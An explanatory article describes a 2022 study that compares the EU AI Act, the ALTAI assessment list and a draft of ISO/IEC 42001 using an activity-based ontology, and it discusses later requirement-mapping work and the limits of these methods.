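# Delaram Golpayegani's comparison of the EU AI Act, ALTAI and ISO/IEC 42001

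## The three documents and why they were compared

*Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents*, by Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis (2022), compares three texts on how organisations should develop and manage artificial intelligence. They are the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal; the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire by experts the European Commission had appointed; and a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation directs and checks its work with AI. Golpayegani and her colleagues presented the paper at the 30th Irish Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science, held in Cork on 8 and 9 December 2022.

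Golpayegani was then a doctoral student at the ADAPT Centre, a digital technology research centre at Trinity College Dublin. Lewis was her main supervisor and Pandit her co-supervisor. She is now a research fellow there. According to her Trinity staff profile, *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*, she is also a member of the National Standards Authority of Ireland and takes part in the European and international committees on AI standards.

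Organisations that work with AI face "multiple and sometimes conflicting guidelines, standards, and legislations", and Golpayegani and co-authors call conforming to all of them a serious challenge. They offered an "initial" comparison while the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 were still in draft, because they thought it prudent to look for gaps and conflicts early and so avoid a fragmented landscape and a confused market. In 2022, for example, a company selling software for screening job applicants could already work through ALTAI, prepare for a certificate under the coming ISO standard, which its customers might want to see, and expect a law with fines attached. All three involve assessing risks and keeping records, so the company would want to know whether work done for one counts towards the others.

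### The proposed AI Act

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. In her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, Golpayegani (2025) counts seven versions up to the final one of July 2024. Three of them existed by the Cork conference in December 2022, the newest only weeks old. The Act was therefore not yet binding, but once adopted it would apply directly in every member state.

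The proposal sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. In an October 2022 keynote, *Semantic Models in Integrating AI Regulations and Standards*, Lewis lays out four tiers. The Act would ban practices of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet certain requirements and pass a conformity assessment, a check carried out by the provider in some cases and by an outside body in others. Some systems, including chatbots, carry a transparency duty so that people can know they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems face no restrictions.

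Most of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety part of a product, covered by older EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses in Annex III, which include biometric identification, education, recruitment, credit, policing and border control. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Golpayegani noted in an explainer for ADAPT that the provider is responsible for classifying the system correctly.

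Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for a high-risk system:

- Article 9: a risk management system that runs through the AI system's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, takes account of what comes to light after sale, and adopts measures against them.
- Article 10: governance of the data for training, validation and testing, including a check for possible biases.
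- Article 11: technical documentation, which must exist before the system goes on the market.
- Article 12: automatic logging of events while the system runs.
- Article 13: instructions for users, and enough transparency for them to interpret the output.
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system and override or stop it.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

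Article 17 requires the provider to keep a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions that cover thirteen listed subjects. These include a strategy for complying with the law, testing procedures, data management, the risk management required by Article 9, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and a framework setting out who in the company is responsible for what. Because Article 17 concerns the company, while Articles 9 to 15 mostly concern a particular system, it is the obvious place to look for common ground with a management standard.

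### ALTAI

ALTAI is older than the proposal. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. After a pilot it turned them into the assessment list, which came out in July 2020, as *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The guidelines contain seven requirements, and the list follows them:

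1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Several of these headings are close to the subjects of Articles 9 to 15 because the Act draws on the expert group's guidelines. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes those guidelines as the backbone of the Act's whole approach to trustworthiness. Other headings, such as environmental well-being, have no counterpart among the subjects of those seven articles.

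Under each heading, ALTAI lists questions for the people who build or use a system to answer about their own work. One question under fairness is whether the organisation has a strategy or procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, both in the input data and in the algorithm's design. Another, under human oversight, is whether there is a stop button or some other procedure for safely aborting an operation. Completing the list is voluntary, no authority checks the answers, and an organisation that answers "no" throughout has broken no rule. ALTAI is useful because answering the questions makes a team notice what it has not thought about.

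### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, starting in August 2020 according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The standard is for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, a much broader group than the providers of high-risk systems. It is voluntary, like ALTAI, but one commercially important difference is that outside auditors can certify that an organisation conforms to it, as *LAAF* (2026) explains.

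ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to a family of management system standards, whose best-known members are ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. McGarr, writing for Britain's standards body during the drafting, explains in *How a standard in development (ISO/IEC 42001) can meet collective AI Governance* that a management system sets out the processes an organisation needs to follow to meet its objectives. All of the standards in the family share one sequence of clauses, called the harmonised structure. Clauses 1 to 3 cover preliminaries such as scope and definitions, and the requirements start at clause 4. The table follows Lewis's outline of the requirements.

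| Clause | Subject | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Works out its own circumstances and what interested parties expect; sets the scope of the management system |
| 5 | Leadership | Shows commitment from the top, sets a policy, assigns roles and responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Addresses risks and opportunities, sets objectives, plans changes |
| 7 | Support | Provides resources and competent people, raises awareness, handles communication, controls documents |
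| 8 | Operation | Plans, carries out and controls its processes |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitors and measures, runs internal audits, holds management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrects failures to conform and keeps improving the system |

Hardly anything in this table is about AI, and all of it would be familiar to a reader of ISO 9001. The main clauses address AI at a few points. In the final draft of 2023, which NIST, the US standards agency, matched against its own AI risk framework, these include AI risk assessment, AI risk treatment and AI system impact assessment. Most of the AI-specific content is in the annexed controls, which are measures an organisation can adopt to deal with the risks it has found. Lewis's keynote groups these controls under nine headings, B.2 to B.10, in a list marked provisional. They cover AI policies, internal organisation and reporting, resources,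 impact assessment, the development life cycle, data, information for interested parties (including news of incidents), the use of AI systems, and relations with third parties.

The basic unit is a sentence containing "shall". Under clause 4.2 of the draft, for example, the organisation shall determine which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, what those parties require, and which of their requirements it will address. The organisation draws up this list itself, which a provider under the AI Act cannot do because the legislature has already decided whom the rules protect and what counts as high risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) similarly observes that the published standard governs an organisation's processes, and that the meaning of "high risk" has to come from context, a contract or the law. An organisation could therefore run an exemplary management system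 and still sell an AI system that fails Article 15 of the Act.

The authors most likely used the Draft International Standard (DIS) of ISO/IEC 42001, the version that goes out to national bodies and the public for comment. Lewis refers to the text by that name in slides dated 23 October 2022. AI Standards Hub dates the draft stage slightly later, to 9 November, but members of standards committees commonly see texts before the public does. According to McGarr, the public consultation ran until 10 January 2023, so it was still open when the conference met. The final draft, in September 2023, and the published standard, that December, both came too late for the paper.

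### How a standard acquires legal weight

EU product law connects two of the three documents, the AI Act and the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001. Since 2008 the EU has written its product laws to a common pattern, in which the law states only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows that pattern; Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Lewis contrasts the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which was "fairly self-contained", with the newer digital laws, which rely on harmonised standards being available.

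A standard becomes a harmonised standard, and gains legal effect, in several steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in support of a particular law. For the AI Act it sent them a draft request in December 2022, the very month of the Cork conference, and the official one in May 2023.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, develops a new European standard or takes over an international one, adapting it where necessary.
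3. The committee adds a table, known as Annex Z, that maps the standard to the requirements of the law. Smith (2026), in *AI regulation, standards and reality*, describes this division of labour: the technical groundwork happens internationally, in SC 42, and the European text ties it to the regulation.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal of the EU. Until it does so the standard has no special legal standing, however good it is.
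5. A provider whose system conforms to the cited standard benefits from Article 40: authorities must presume that the system meets those requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still show that a system does not comply. The standard is also voluntary. A provider may demonstrate conformity another way, but must then argue directly from the text of the law, which is slower and less certain.

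The fit between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act therefore mattered in 2022. If the standard already covered most of what the Act would require of a provider's management, JTC 21 could adopt it with light changes, and a company could run one management system for Europe and everywhere else. If the fit was poor, somebody would have to write a separate European standard, and companies would have two to follow. Golpayegani's thesis still calls ISO/IEC 42001 a strong candidate for harmonisation, because providers have to address the Act's requirements within a quality management system, but the European Commission has since found the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's.

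According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the draft applies to the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems. That chapter ends at Article 15, and Article 17, the provision closest to ISO/IEC 42001, is in the next one. On a literal reading, then, even a perfect match between the standard and Article 17 would not by itself trigger the presumption.

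Lewis also raised the problem of access. ISO, IEC and their European counterparts hold copyright in their standards, which limits how much researchers can share of any model they derive from the texts. Lewis argued that the Commission should secure free and open access to standards that put protections of fundamental rights into practice, and treated this as a matter of legitimacy. The AI Act and ALTAI are free to read, but readers normally have to buy ISO/IEC 42001, which might one day define compliance.

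### A common form for the comparison

The EU AI Act sets legal duties attached to products, ALTAI is a list of questions for project teams, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for whole organisations, so their provisions can't be matched directly. Golpayegani and colleagues therefore identified the activities that each document calls for and described them with an upper-level ontology. An ontology is a formal, computer-readable list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them, and an upper-level one has only a few very general categories. The researchers published their results in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a web standard that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "provider", "carries out" and "risk assessment", so that other people can query the comparison and add to it.

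## How the documents were made comparable

The upper-level ontology came from earlier work at the same research centre. Lewis, Filip and Pandit (2021), in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, designed it to compare texts by standards committees, legislatures and companies that work separately on their own rules or policies. One intended use was to check how far a standard can meet a regulation's requirements. They first tried it on draft standards from SC 42 and left draft AI legislation and ALTAI for later, and the 2022 paper took up both. Golpayegani recalls that part of the work predates the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so it presumably began with ALTAI and the ISO standard.

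### Entities, activities and agents

The ontology has three core concepts. An Entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An Activity "occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with Entities". An Agent takes part in an activity and may be responsible for it, for the existence of an entity, or for what another agent does. For the company that sells software for screening job applicants, the training data is an entity, testing the software for bias is an activity, and the company itself is an agent.

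A handful of relations connect the three concepts:

- An activity *uses* an entity: the bias test uses a set of past applications.
- An activity *generates* an entity: the test generates a report, which did not exist before.
- An entity is *attributedTo* an agent. This is a shortcut for assigning responsibility when nobody has specified the activity behind the entity.
- An activity is *associatedWith* an agent who is involved in it.
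- An activity is *informedBy* another activity, when one depends on the other and the modeller does not need to name what passes between them.
- An activity is *partOf* a larger one, as the bias test is part of validating the software.

Others cover delegation between agents, the derivation of one entity from another, and the ways in which managers direct, evaluate, monitor and control work.

Lewis and colleagues took their definitions of the three concepts, and all of the listed relations except *partOf*, from PROV-O, a web standard for recording provenance (where a thing came from, who made it and how). They put the relations into the present tense because PROV-O records what has already happened ("used"), whereas a standard or a law describes what an organisation is to do.

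Golpayegani and colleagues kept one distinction from the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a very general ontology widely used in biomedical research. BFO separates things that persist through time, such as a dataset (an Entity), from things that unfold in time, such as a training run (an Activity). They did not adopt the rest of BFO because using it consistently requires a centrally controlled programme and skilled modellers. That might suit a single committee checking its own drafts, but no central authority coordinates the European Parliament, ISO and a company's policy team. PROV-O and RDF let each of them publish its own terms and link them to the others'. Researchers had also already used PROV-O to represent GDPR compliance, both before and after the regulated activity.

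Lewis and colleagues also departed from BFO on responsibility. BFO treats an organisational role as one more kind of persisting thing, but they made Agent a core concept because a rule is of little use unless somebody has to follow it.

### Seventeen management activities

To compare documents, the researchers also needed a fixed set of activities to match them against. They took it from the future ISO/IEC 42001, although SC 42 had only begun to write that standard. This was possible because the harmonised structure fixed most of the clause headings in advance. Lewis and colleagues turned it into 17 activities, labelled A1 to A17, and 21 entities, mostly plans and records, that the activities produce and consume. They assigned 14 of the activities to the organisation as a whole and three to top management. Some of the rows are:

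| Activity | Clause | Responsible | Uses | Generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Understand the organisation and its context | 4.1 | Organisation | – | Internal and external issues (E1) |
| A2 Understand stakeholders' needs and expectations | 4.2 | Organisation | E1 | Stakeholders (E2); their requirements (E3) |
| A4 Establish policy | 5.2 | Top management | E1, E2, E3 | AI policy (E5) |
| A6 Address risks and opportunities | 6.1 | Organisation | E1, E2, E3 | AI risk management plan (E7) |
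| A12 Plan and control AI processes | 8.1 | Organisation | E6 to E9 | Operational process control plan (E14) |
| A14 Internal audit | 9.2 | Organisation | E3 to E6, E15, E16 | Audit plan (E17); audit results (E18) |

The entities link the rows into chains. For example, A1 and A2 produce the three records that A6 needs, and A6 produces a plan that A12 and other rows use. A reader can therefore trace an operational control back to the stakeholder requirement that led to it, or find that no such requirement exists.

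To add another document, a modeller breaks its text into activities and links each to one of the 17. Lewis and colleagues did this with a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI terms, which describes the life cycle of an AI system. For example, they made "risk assessment and treatment planning" part of A6 and "determine stakeholders' requirements" part of A2. They found SC 42's drafts broadly consistent with the management structure, though each concentrated on different areas of it.

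Golpayegani and colleagues applied the same ontology to their three documents. Their RDF graph is more practical than a printed table because somebody can change only the affected links when a new draft of the Act comes out, and a critic can identify exactly which link they dispute.

The set of activities was provisional. The 2021 table has 17, but in the October 2022 keynote Lewis set out the harmonised structure as 21 activities. The four missing from the table are establishing the management system, demonstrating leadership, planning changes to the system, and creating and controlling documents. In the table, documents appear only as by-products of other activities. The omission of document control would matter most in a comparison with the AI Act, which has a separate article on technical documentation.

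### One activity worked through

Activity A6, "address risks and opportunities", shows how the method works. In RDF its row becomes the following, with the web addresses that real RDF would contain left out:

```
A6   type           Activity
A6   label          "Address risks and opportunities"
A6   seeAlso        ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1
A6   attributedTo   Organisation
A6   uses           E1 (internal and external issues)
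A6   uses           E2 (stakeholders)
A6   uses           E3 (stakeholder requirements)
A6   generates      E7 (AI risk management plan)
```

(The fourth statement follows the heading in the 2021 table. By the ontology's own definitions it should be *associatedWith*, since A6 is an activity and *attributedTo* is for entities.)

ALTAI has to be rephrased before it fits. Under technical robustness and safety, one of its questions is whether the team has put in place a process to continuously measure and assess risks. Turning the question into the thing that a "yes" would describe gives an activity. The statements below are an illustration of the method, not links taken from the 2022 paper:

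```
ALTAI-risk   type             Activity
ALTAI-risk   label            "Continuously measure and assess risks"
ALTAI-risk   associatedWith   Project team
ALTAI-risk   partOf           A6
```

Article 9 of the proposed Act takes more work. Its opening sentence says that a risk management system "shall be established, implemented, documented and maintained", without saying by whom. The modeller has to fetch the agent from Article 16, which makes providers responsible for seeing that their high-risk systems comply. The article also contains several steps, so it becomes one activity with smaller ones inside it. These statements, too, are illustrative:

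```
Art9       type             Activity
Art9       label            "Run a risk management system for a high-risk AI system"
Art9       associatedWith   Provider
Art9       partOf           A6
Art9-2b    label            "Evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse"
Art9-2b    partOf           Art9
Art9-2c    label            "Evaluate risks that come to light after sale"
Art9-2c    uses             Post-market monitoring data
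Art9-2c    partOf           Art9
Art9-2d    label            "Adopt suitable risk management measures"
Art9-2d    partOf           Art9
```

Because *partOf* is transitive (a part of a part is a part of the whole), a computer can infer that each of these steps also belongs to A6. A query of the graph for what the three documents require on risk would return the clause, the question and the article together.

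In a real example, Lewis's keynote restates the same article as questions that a risk ontology must be able to answer. Article 9(2)(b) becomes a question about which risks are associated with the AI system, and Article 9(2)(d) becomes one about the measures in place to prevent, detect, mitigate or eliminate them. Lewis took a further question, about the consequences of a risk, from ISO's general risk management standard, so the researchers were already using ISO's vocabulary to supplement the Act's.

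### Why activities

Lewis and colleagues thought it was too early to compare the documents by their principles, such as transparency, which all three address. SC 42 had listed characteristics that a trustworthy AI system could have, including robustness, fairness and explainability, but many of them still had no good definition for AI. A comparison based on those terms would have found agreement wherever two documents used the same word, even if the meanings differed. People who disagree about what fairness is can still agree on whether a company tests for bias, and the researchers hoped that agreement on processes would help the definitions converge over time.

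They also noticed that existing schemes for describing trustworthy datasets and models often define a characteristic by the activities behind it, such as risk assessment. Auditors can check such activities when certifying a management system.

I think the argument about definitions is the strongest of these, but it only postpones the problem. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which describes later ontologies for the Act, reports that the Act and ISO/IEC 22989 share many terms but sometimes define them differently or arrange them in different hierarchies. The ontologies' developers had to choose between the two, and used the standards' definitions only where the Act had none.

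### What a shared activity can hide

The illustration groups A6, the ALTAI question and Article 9 together. An organisation that has done everything in A6 has not necessarily done everything in Article 9, although a literal reading of *partOf* implies that it has. The reasons for this show what the method leaves out.

One difference is who has to act. Any organisation with an AI management system has to carry out A6, even if it is not a provider. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* lists AI customers and partners among the roles in the published standard. The ontology can record this difference because each activity has its own agent, but a reader who follows only the links between activities will not see it.

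The ontology has no relation for how binding an activity is, so it represents a legal duty, a certification requirement and a voluntary question in the same way. In *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) treat a match as partial if one text has "shall" where the other has "should", "may" or "can", or if the two define a concept differently. They also chose looser links for TAIR, their finer mapping, which can mark two concepts as "related" without implying that doing one amounts to doing the other.

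Two organisations can also carry out the same activity to very different standards. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a voice recognition system that misrecognises the same words in different accents. How much error is acceptable may depend on different considerations in ambulance dispatch than in the assessment of primary school pupils. The graph would show identical matches for the two providers because both "assess risks".

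The most serious difference is in whom the activity protects, and it shows in the row for A6. A6 starts from a record of issues that affect the management system's outcomes, and so from what might stop the organisation from meeting its own objectives, whereas Article 9 starts from harm to other people. Golpayegani finds the same mismatch in ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk, which deals mainly with risks to the organisation and says little about individuals and society. Her thesis contains a partial answer, which is that when a provider's high-risk system harms people's health, safety or rights, the harm damages the provider's reputation and so becomes a risk to the organisation. This applies only if the harm becomes known. An applicant whom the screening software wrongly rejects may never find out why, and the company may never face any consequences.

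Such people can also enter A6 as stakeholders, since ISO's definition includes anyone affected by a decision. But the organisation has to identify them, and Lewis and colleagues warn that people outside the chain of suppliers and customers, such as a pedestrian injured by an automated vehicle, can be hard to identify and consult.

Some requirements concern properties rather than activities. Article 15, for example, requires the AI system to be accurate. A modeller can restate this as "test the system's accuracy", but a provider can test diligently and still have an inaccurate system. The ontology can represent properties as "trustworthy characteristics" of entities, but a comparison that concentrates on activities makes little use of this.

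The 17 activities are also very broad. When Lewis and colleagues mapped the AI life cycle, every top-level stage except retirement fell within A6. Because A6 covers design, deployment and monitoring, it will match almost any provision that mentions risk, so a match with A6 is weak evidence that two documents agree. Failing to find a match for a provision is more informative, provided that the provision describes an activity.

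Even then, the gap may be in the set of activities rather than in the standard, because Lewis and colleagues derived the 17 activities from the harmonised structure, which does not include the annexed controls of ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2022 Lewis still listed modelling those controls as a next step. For example, an AI Act provision on training data could match none of the 17 activities but still have a counterpart among the controls on data.

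## Where the three documents match and where they do not

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for what Golpayegani later called the "potential alignment" between the three documents. In the October 2022 keynote, Lewis said that comparing ALTAI with the ISO management structure "indicates good potential match to ethical requirements". Lewis also described that structure as a basis for the quality system that the AI Act requires.

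The word "potential" matters in both accounts because a management system standard contains no ethical values of its own, only a procedure for handling the requirements an organisation takes on. Ethical requirements enter through clause 4.2, as the needs of interested parties. Lewis used ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility, to show who these parties might be: workers (labour practices), future generations (the environment), local communities and, for human rights, everyone. ALTAI's questions about emissions or about workers losing their skills can therefore fit into the ISO structure. But under clause 4.2 the organisation also decides which of these needs its management system will address, so the match holds only in organisations that choose to address them.

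The comparison was also meant to help the people writing standards. While ISO/IEC 42001 was still under development, Golpayegani systematically mapped ALTAI to it and submitted the mapping to JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. The committee could use the mapping to see which ethical questions a European version of the standard would have to add.

### Clause by clause

The table below illustrates how such a match might look, but it is not the 2022 paper's own mapping. The table combines Lewis's outline of the ISO clauses, duties from the proposed AI Act, and the content of ALTAI as Mock, Schmitz and colleagues (2021) summarise it in *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

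| ISO clause | Nearest matter in ALTAI | Nearest duty in the proposed AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Consult affected groups on what "fair" should mean; involve stakeholders in design | Article 9: consider whether the system is likely to affect children |
| 5 Leadership | Consider an ethics review board or other oversight of accountability | Article 17: a compliance strategy and a framework of responsibilities |
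| 6 Planning | Assess risks from faults and misuse; assess effects on rights, work and the environment | Article 9: a risk management system |
| 7 Support | Train the people who oversee the system; keep records | Articles 11 and 18: technical documentation; Article 17: management of resources |
| 8 Operation | Test for accuracy, bias and resistance to attack | Articles 10 and 15: data governance, accuracy and robustness; Article 17: testing procedures |
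| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor accuracy in use; make audits possible | Article 17: monitoring after sale |
| 10 Improvement | Let people report bias and other problems; offer redress | Article 21: correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |

Every row has an entry in every column, which fits Lewis's verdict, but some matches are much closer than others. The matches for clauses 5 and 7 are fairly close because a company has to decide who is responsible for what, find competent people and keep records whichever document it starts from.

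Clauses 9 and 10 match less well than their headings suggest, because they concern the management system, while the Act's duties concern the product. Suppose the company selling screening software runs an internal audit and finds that its staff followed every testing procedure. The audit could still miss that the software has become less accurate for older applicants since its launch, which monitoring the product after sale is supposed to reveal. The ISO draft does cover monitoring of the AI system itself, but in the annexed controls (B.6.2.5 in Lewis's list). Similarly, a company can satisfy clause 10 by fixing a faulty procedure, while Article 21 may require it to take its product off the market.

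Each document also has provisions with no close counterpart in the other two. In the Act, the largest group is duties towards public authorities. A provider has to put its system through a conformity assessment, affix the CE mark, register certain systems in an EU database and report serious incidents. ALTAI has no equivalent because it involves no authority. The ISO draft has a control on communicating incidents to interested parties, which could include a regulator, but a company following it still has to check the law to find out whom to tell and when.

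Of the three documents, ALTAI covers a system's effects on people and society most extensively. It includes users who become over-reliant on a system or even addicted to it, accessibility for people with special needs, the loss of skills at work, and effects on democracy. A company could address all of these in an ISO impact assessment. The Act covers them only where they amount to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

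The ISO standard has the most detailed provisions on how managers check their own organisation. Internal audits and management reviews are central to its clause 9, but neither is among the thirteen subjects of Article 17 of the AI Act.

### An earlier comparison that included the controls

Mock and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, had already compared the same three documents in October 2021, along with a German catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. They used a working draft of ISO/IEC 42001, two stages before the Draft International Standard. They organised their comparison by topic instead of by activity. Four topics cover processes (risk management, resources, accountability and data governance), and eight cover mostly technical matters such as reliability, transparency and fairness. They also included the controls annexed to the standard, which the 17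 activities of the Dublin ontology leave out.

They reached a similar overall conclusion to Lewis's but stated it more confidently. They found a "big overlap" between the process requirements of the ISO draft and the proposed Act, and concluded that conforming to the standard would "surely" help companies comply with the law. Both texts, for example, provide for monitoring an AI system after sale. The draft's recommendations include watching for errors, changes in the data that make a model out of date, and changes in performance when a system keeps learning.

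Mock and colleagues judged the draft sufficient on technical matters in a limited sense, because an organisation following it would set up processes to deal with the properties that ALTAI and the Act call for. However, the draft addressed these properties only in its controls, which they describe as recommendations and which an organisation may supplement with its own. The parts of the draft closest to ALTAI therefore left an organisation the most freedom. Mock and colleagues expected regulators and certification bodies to turn the controls into something an auditor could check.

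The controls also affect how the documents compare on risk. Activity A6 starts from the organisation's own objectives, while Article 9 starts from harm to others. Mock and colleagues found the same difference in the definitions of risk, but also found that the draft called for an impact assessment covering individuals, society and the organisation. The draft left open whether the organisation does this within its risk assessment or separately. One of their examples is the risk that a system's decision discriminates against somebody. They concluded that the two texts deal with similar issues under different names, "risk" in the Act and "impact" in the standard. A reader who looks only under "risk" in the standard for the counterpart of Article 9 could therefore miss part of it.

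This only partly closes the gap. An impact assessment identifies and documents effects on people, but Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft's assessment covers benefits as well as harms, which may lead an organisation to weigh one against the other. Golpayegani notes that the Act, by contrast, includes no risk-benefit analysis, and in her thesis she defines AI risk only in terms of harms.

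Mock and colleagues differ from Lewis most clearly on the quality management system. They call it the "notable exception" to the overlap because ISO/IEC 42001, unlike ISO 9001, is not formally a quality management standard. Yet they also thought that a company following the draft would meet the AI-specific requirements that Article 17 sets for such a system, so the disagreement is mostly about the requirements that are not specific to AI. Lewis was referring to the structure that all ISO management standards share. Because their clauses correspond, a provider that already has an ISO 9001 system could fit the AI standard into it.

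They were also firmer than Lewis about the limits of any management standard, writing that a certified management system "is not sufficient for" assuring that a company's AI system is trustworthy. They said a company also needs product tests, and gave Fraunhofer's own audit catalogue as an example. The institute therefore had some interest in the conclusion, but the case of the screening software supports it.

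Microsoft sponsored the Fraunhofer work, and the institute belonged to the German committee that follows SC 42's standards. Neither fact discredits the findings, but "surely" was a strong word for a draft that still had several stages to go.

### From activities to single requirements

Both comparisons show that the documents overlap considerably, but a provider needs to know whether meeting the standard also fulfils a particular duty in the Act. *Open Requirements Modelling for Compliance and Conformity of Trustworthy AI* (Hernandez and Lewis, 2023) presents a finer method for this, the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR), which works with single requirements instead of activities. TAIR is therefore a stricter check on the 2022 comparison, though not an independent one, because Golpayegani later joined the work.

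The method has four steps:

1. Extract the defined terms and every sentence containing "shall" or "shall not".
2. Split these sentences into requirements that cannot be divided any further, and record each one in RDF under its article or clause.
3. Link each requirement to the concepts it mentions, including who has to carry it out.
4. Publish the result as a graph that people can search.

Clause 4.2 of the ISO draft, on interested parties, illustrates the effect of the splitting. The first two rows of the following table are from Lewis's keynote, and the third continues the pattern.

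| Requirement | What the organisation shall determine | Linked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.1 | Which interested parties are relevant to the AI management system | Interested party; management system |
| 4.2.2 | What those parties require | Requirement; interested party |
| 4.2.3 | Which of those requirements the management system will address | Requirement; management system |

In the earlier set of 17 activities, the whole clause is one activity, A2, which generates a record of stakeholders and a record of their requirements. These records correspond to the first two rows. Nothing in A2 corresponds to the third row, where a company can decide to leave a requirement aside. When the clause is split, a modeller has to consider this choice separately and can see that it does not apply to legal duties, which the company must meet.

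Article 9 of the AI Act and clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 match at the level of activities, but at most partially at the level of single requirements. For example, Article 9 includes a duty to consider children. A company following clause 4.2 might identify children as an interested party, find out what they need and decide to address it, which would cover much of what the Act requires. But it could also stop after any of these three steps and still conform to the clause.

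For each duty in the Act, Hernandez and Lewis asked whether the standard covers it fully or partly, and which activity or document in the standard corresponds to it. They also allowed for cases where the answer is not yet clear. They extracted 118 requirements for providers from Articles 8 to 13 and 15 to 23, which leaves out Article 14 on human oversight, a subject ALTAI covers at length. They linked the requirements, where relevant, to the 46 terms that the proposed Act defines. Another 23 concepts appeared in the requirements without a definition, including "risk management system", "human oversight" and "children".

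The comparison's clearest result is that the ISO/IEC standards and the Act share few terms. Of the 106 defined concepts drawn from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI terms, only five matched terms in the Act: AI system, risk, training data, validation data and testing data. Of the 25 drawn from ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, only "risk" matched, though "documented information" was close to the Act's "technical documentation".

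"Risk" is the only term that the management standard and the law had in common, and even that match is doubtful. The proposal used the word without defining it. The Act's final text defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, whereas ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad.

Hernandez and Lewis drew two conclusions from the small overlap. First, anyone using the standards to show compliance will have to map the terms carefully. Second, the difference may be appropriate, since the Act is mostly about legal compliance and SC 42's vocabulary is mostly technical, and texts on different subjects are less likely to contradict each other. The second conclusion is reassuring about conflicts, which the 2022 paper also aimed to identify, but not about gaps, because texts with little in common can be free of contradictions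 and still leave things uncovered.

In TAIR, Hernandez and Lewis linked articles of the Act to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, but only with the loose relation "related". An online demonstration, for example, links a requirement from Article 18, on drawing up technical documentation, to a requirement in the management standard. They did not say how many of the 118 duties the standard covers fully, partly or not at all. They wrote that judging this would require knowledge of each high-risk sector and an analysis of the annexed controls and the further SC 42 standards that the controls refer to. That would be a large undertaking, since Lewis counted 29 new high-risk areas and 54 fundamental rights within the Act's reach in a keynote.

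A year later, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) reported the same figures in *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*. They also checked the ontology with software that looks for 32 common design faults, and found only minor ones. This tests whether the ontology is well built, but it would not show whether a lawyer would accept the links between articles and clauses.

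### One article taken further

Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis, who are members of the group, attempted such a judgement for one article of the AI Act. Their paper, *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC*, compares Article 10, on data governance, with ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality. The comparison is relevant to ISO/IEC 42001 because Lewis named ISO/IEC 5259 in the keynote as the supporting standard for ISO/IEC 42001's data controls.

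European standards match clauses to articles on a yes-or-no basis, which Aiyankovil and colleagues considered too crude. They proposed four labels instead: direct alignment, partial alignment, a difference in how binding the wording is, and a difference in definitions. They split Article 10 into 22 requirements and found at least 135 requirements in the ISO series. The article's requirements involved 74 terms that the Act does not define, 44 of them activities.

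They initially found no requirement in Article 10 that aligned directly with one in the ISO series, not even a pair that differed only in using "shall" or "should". They did find some areas of conceptual similarity.

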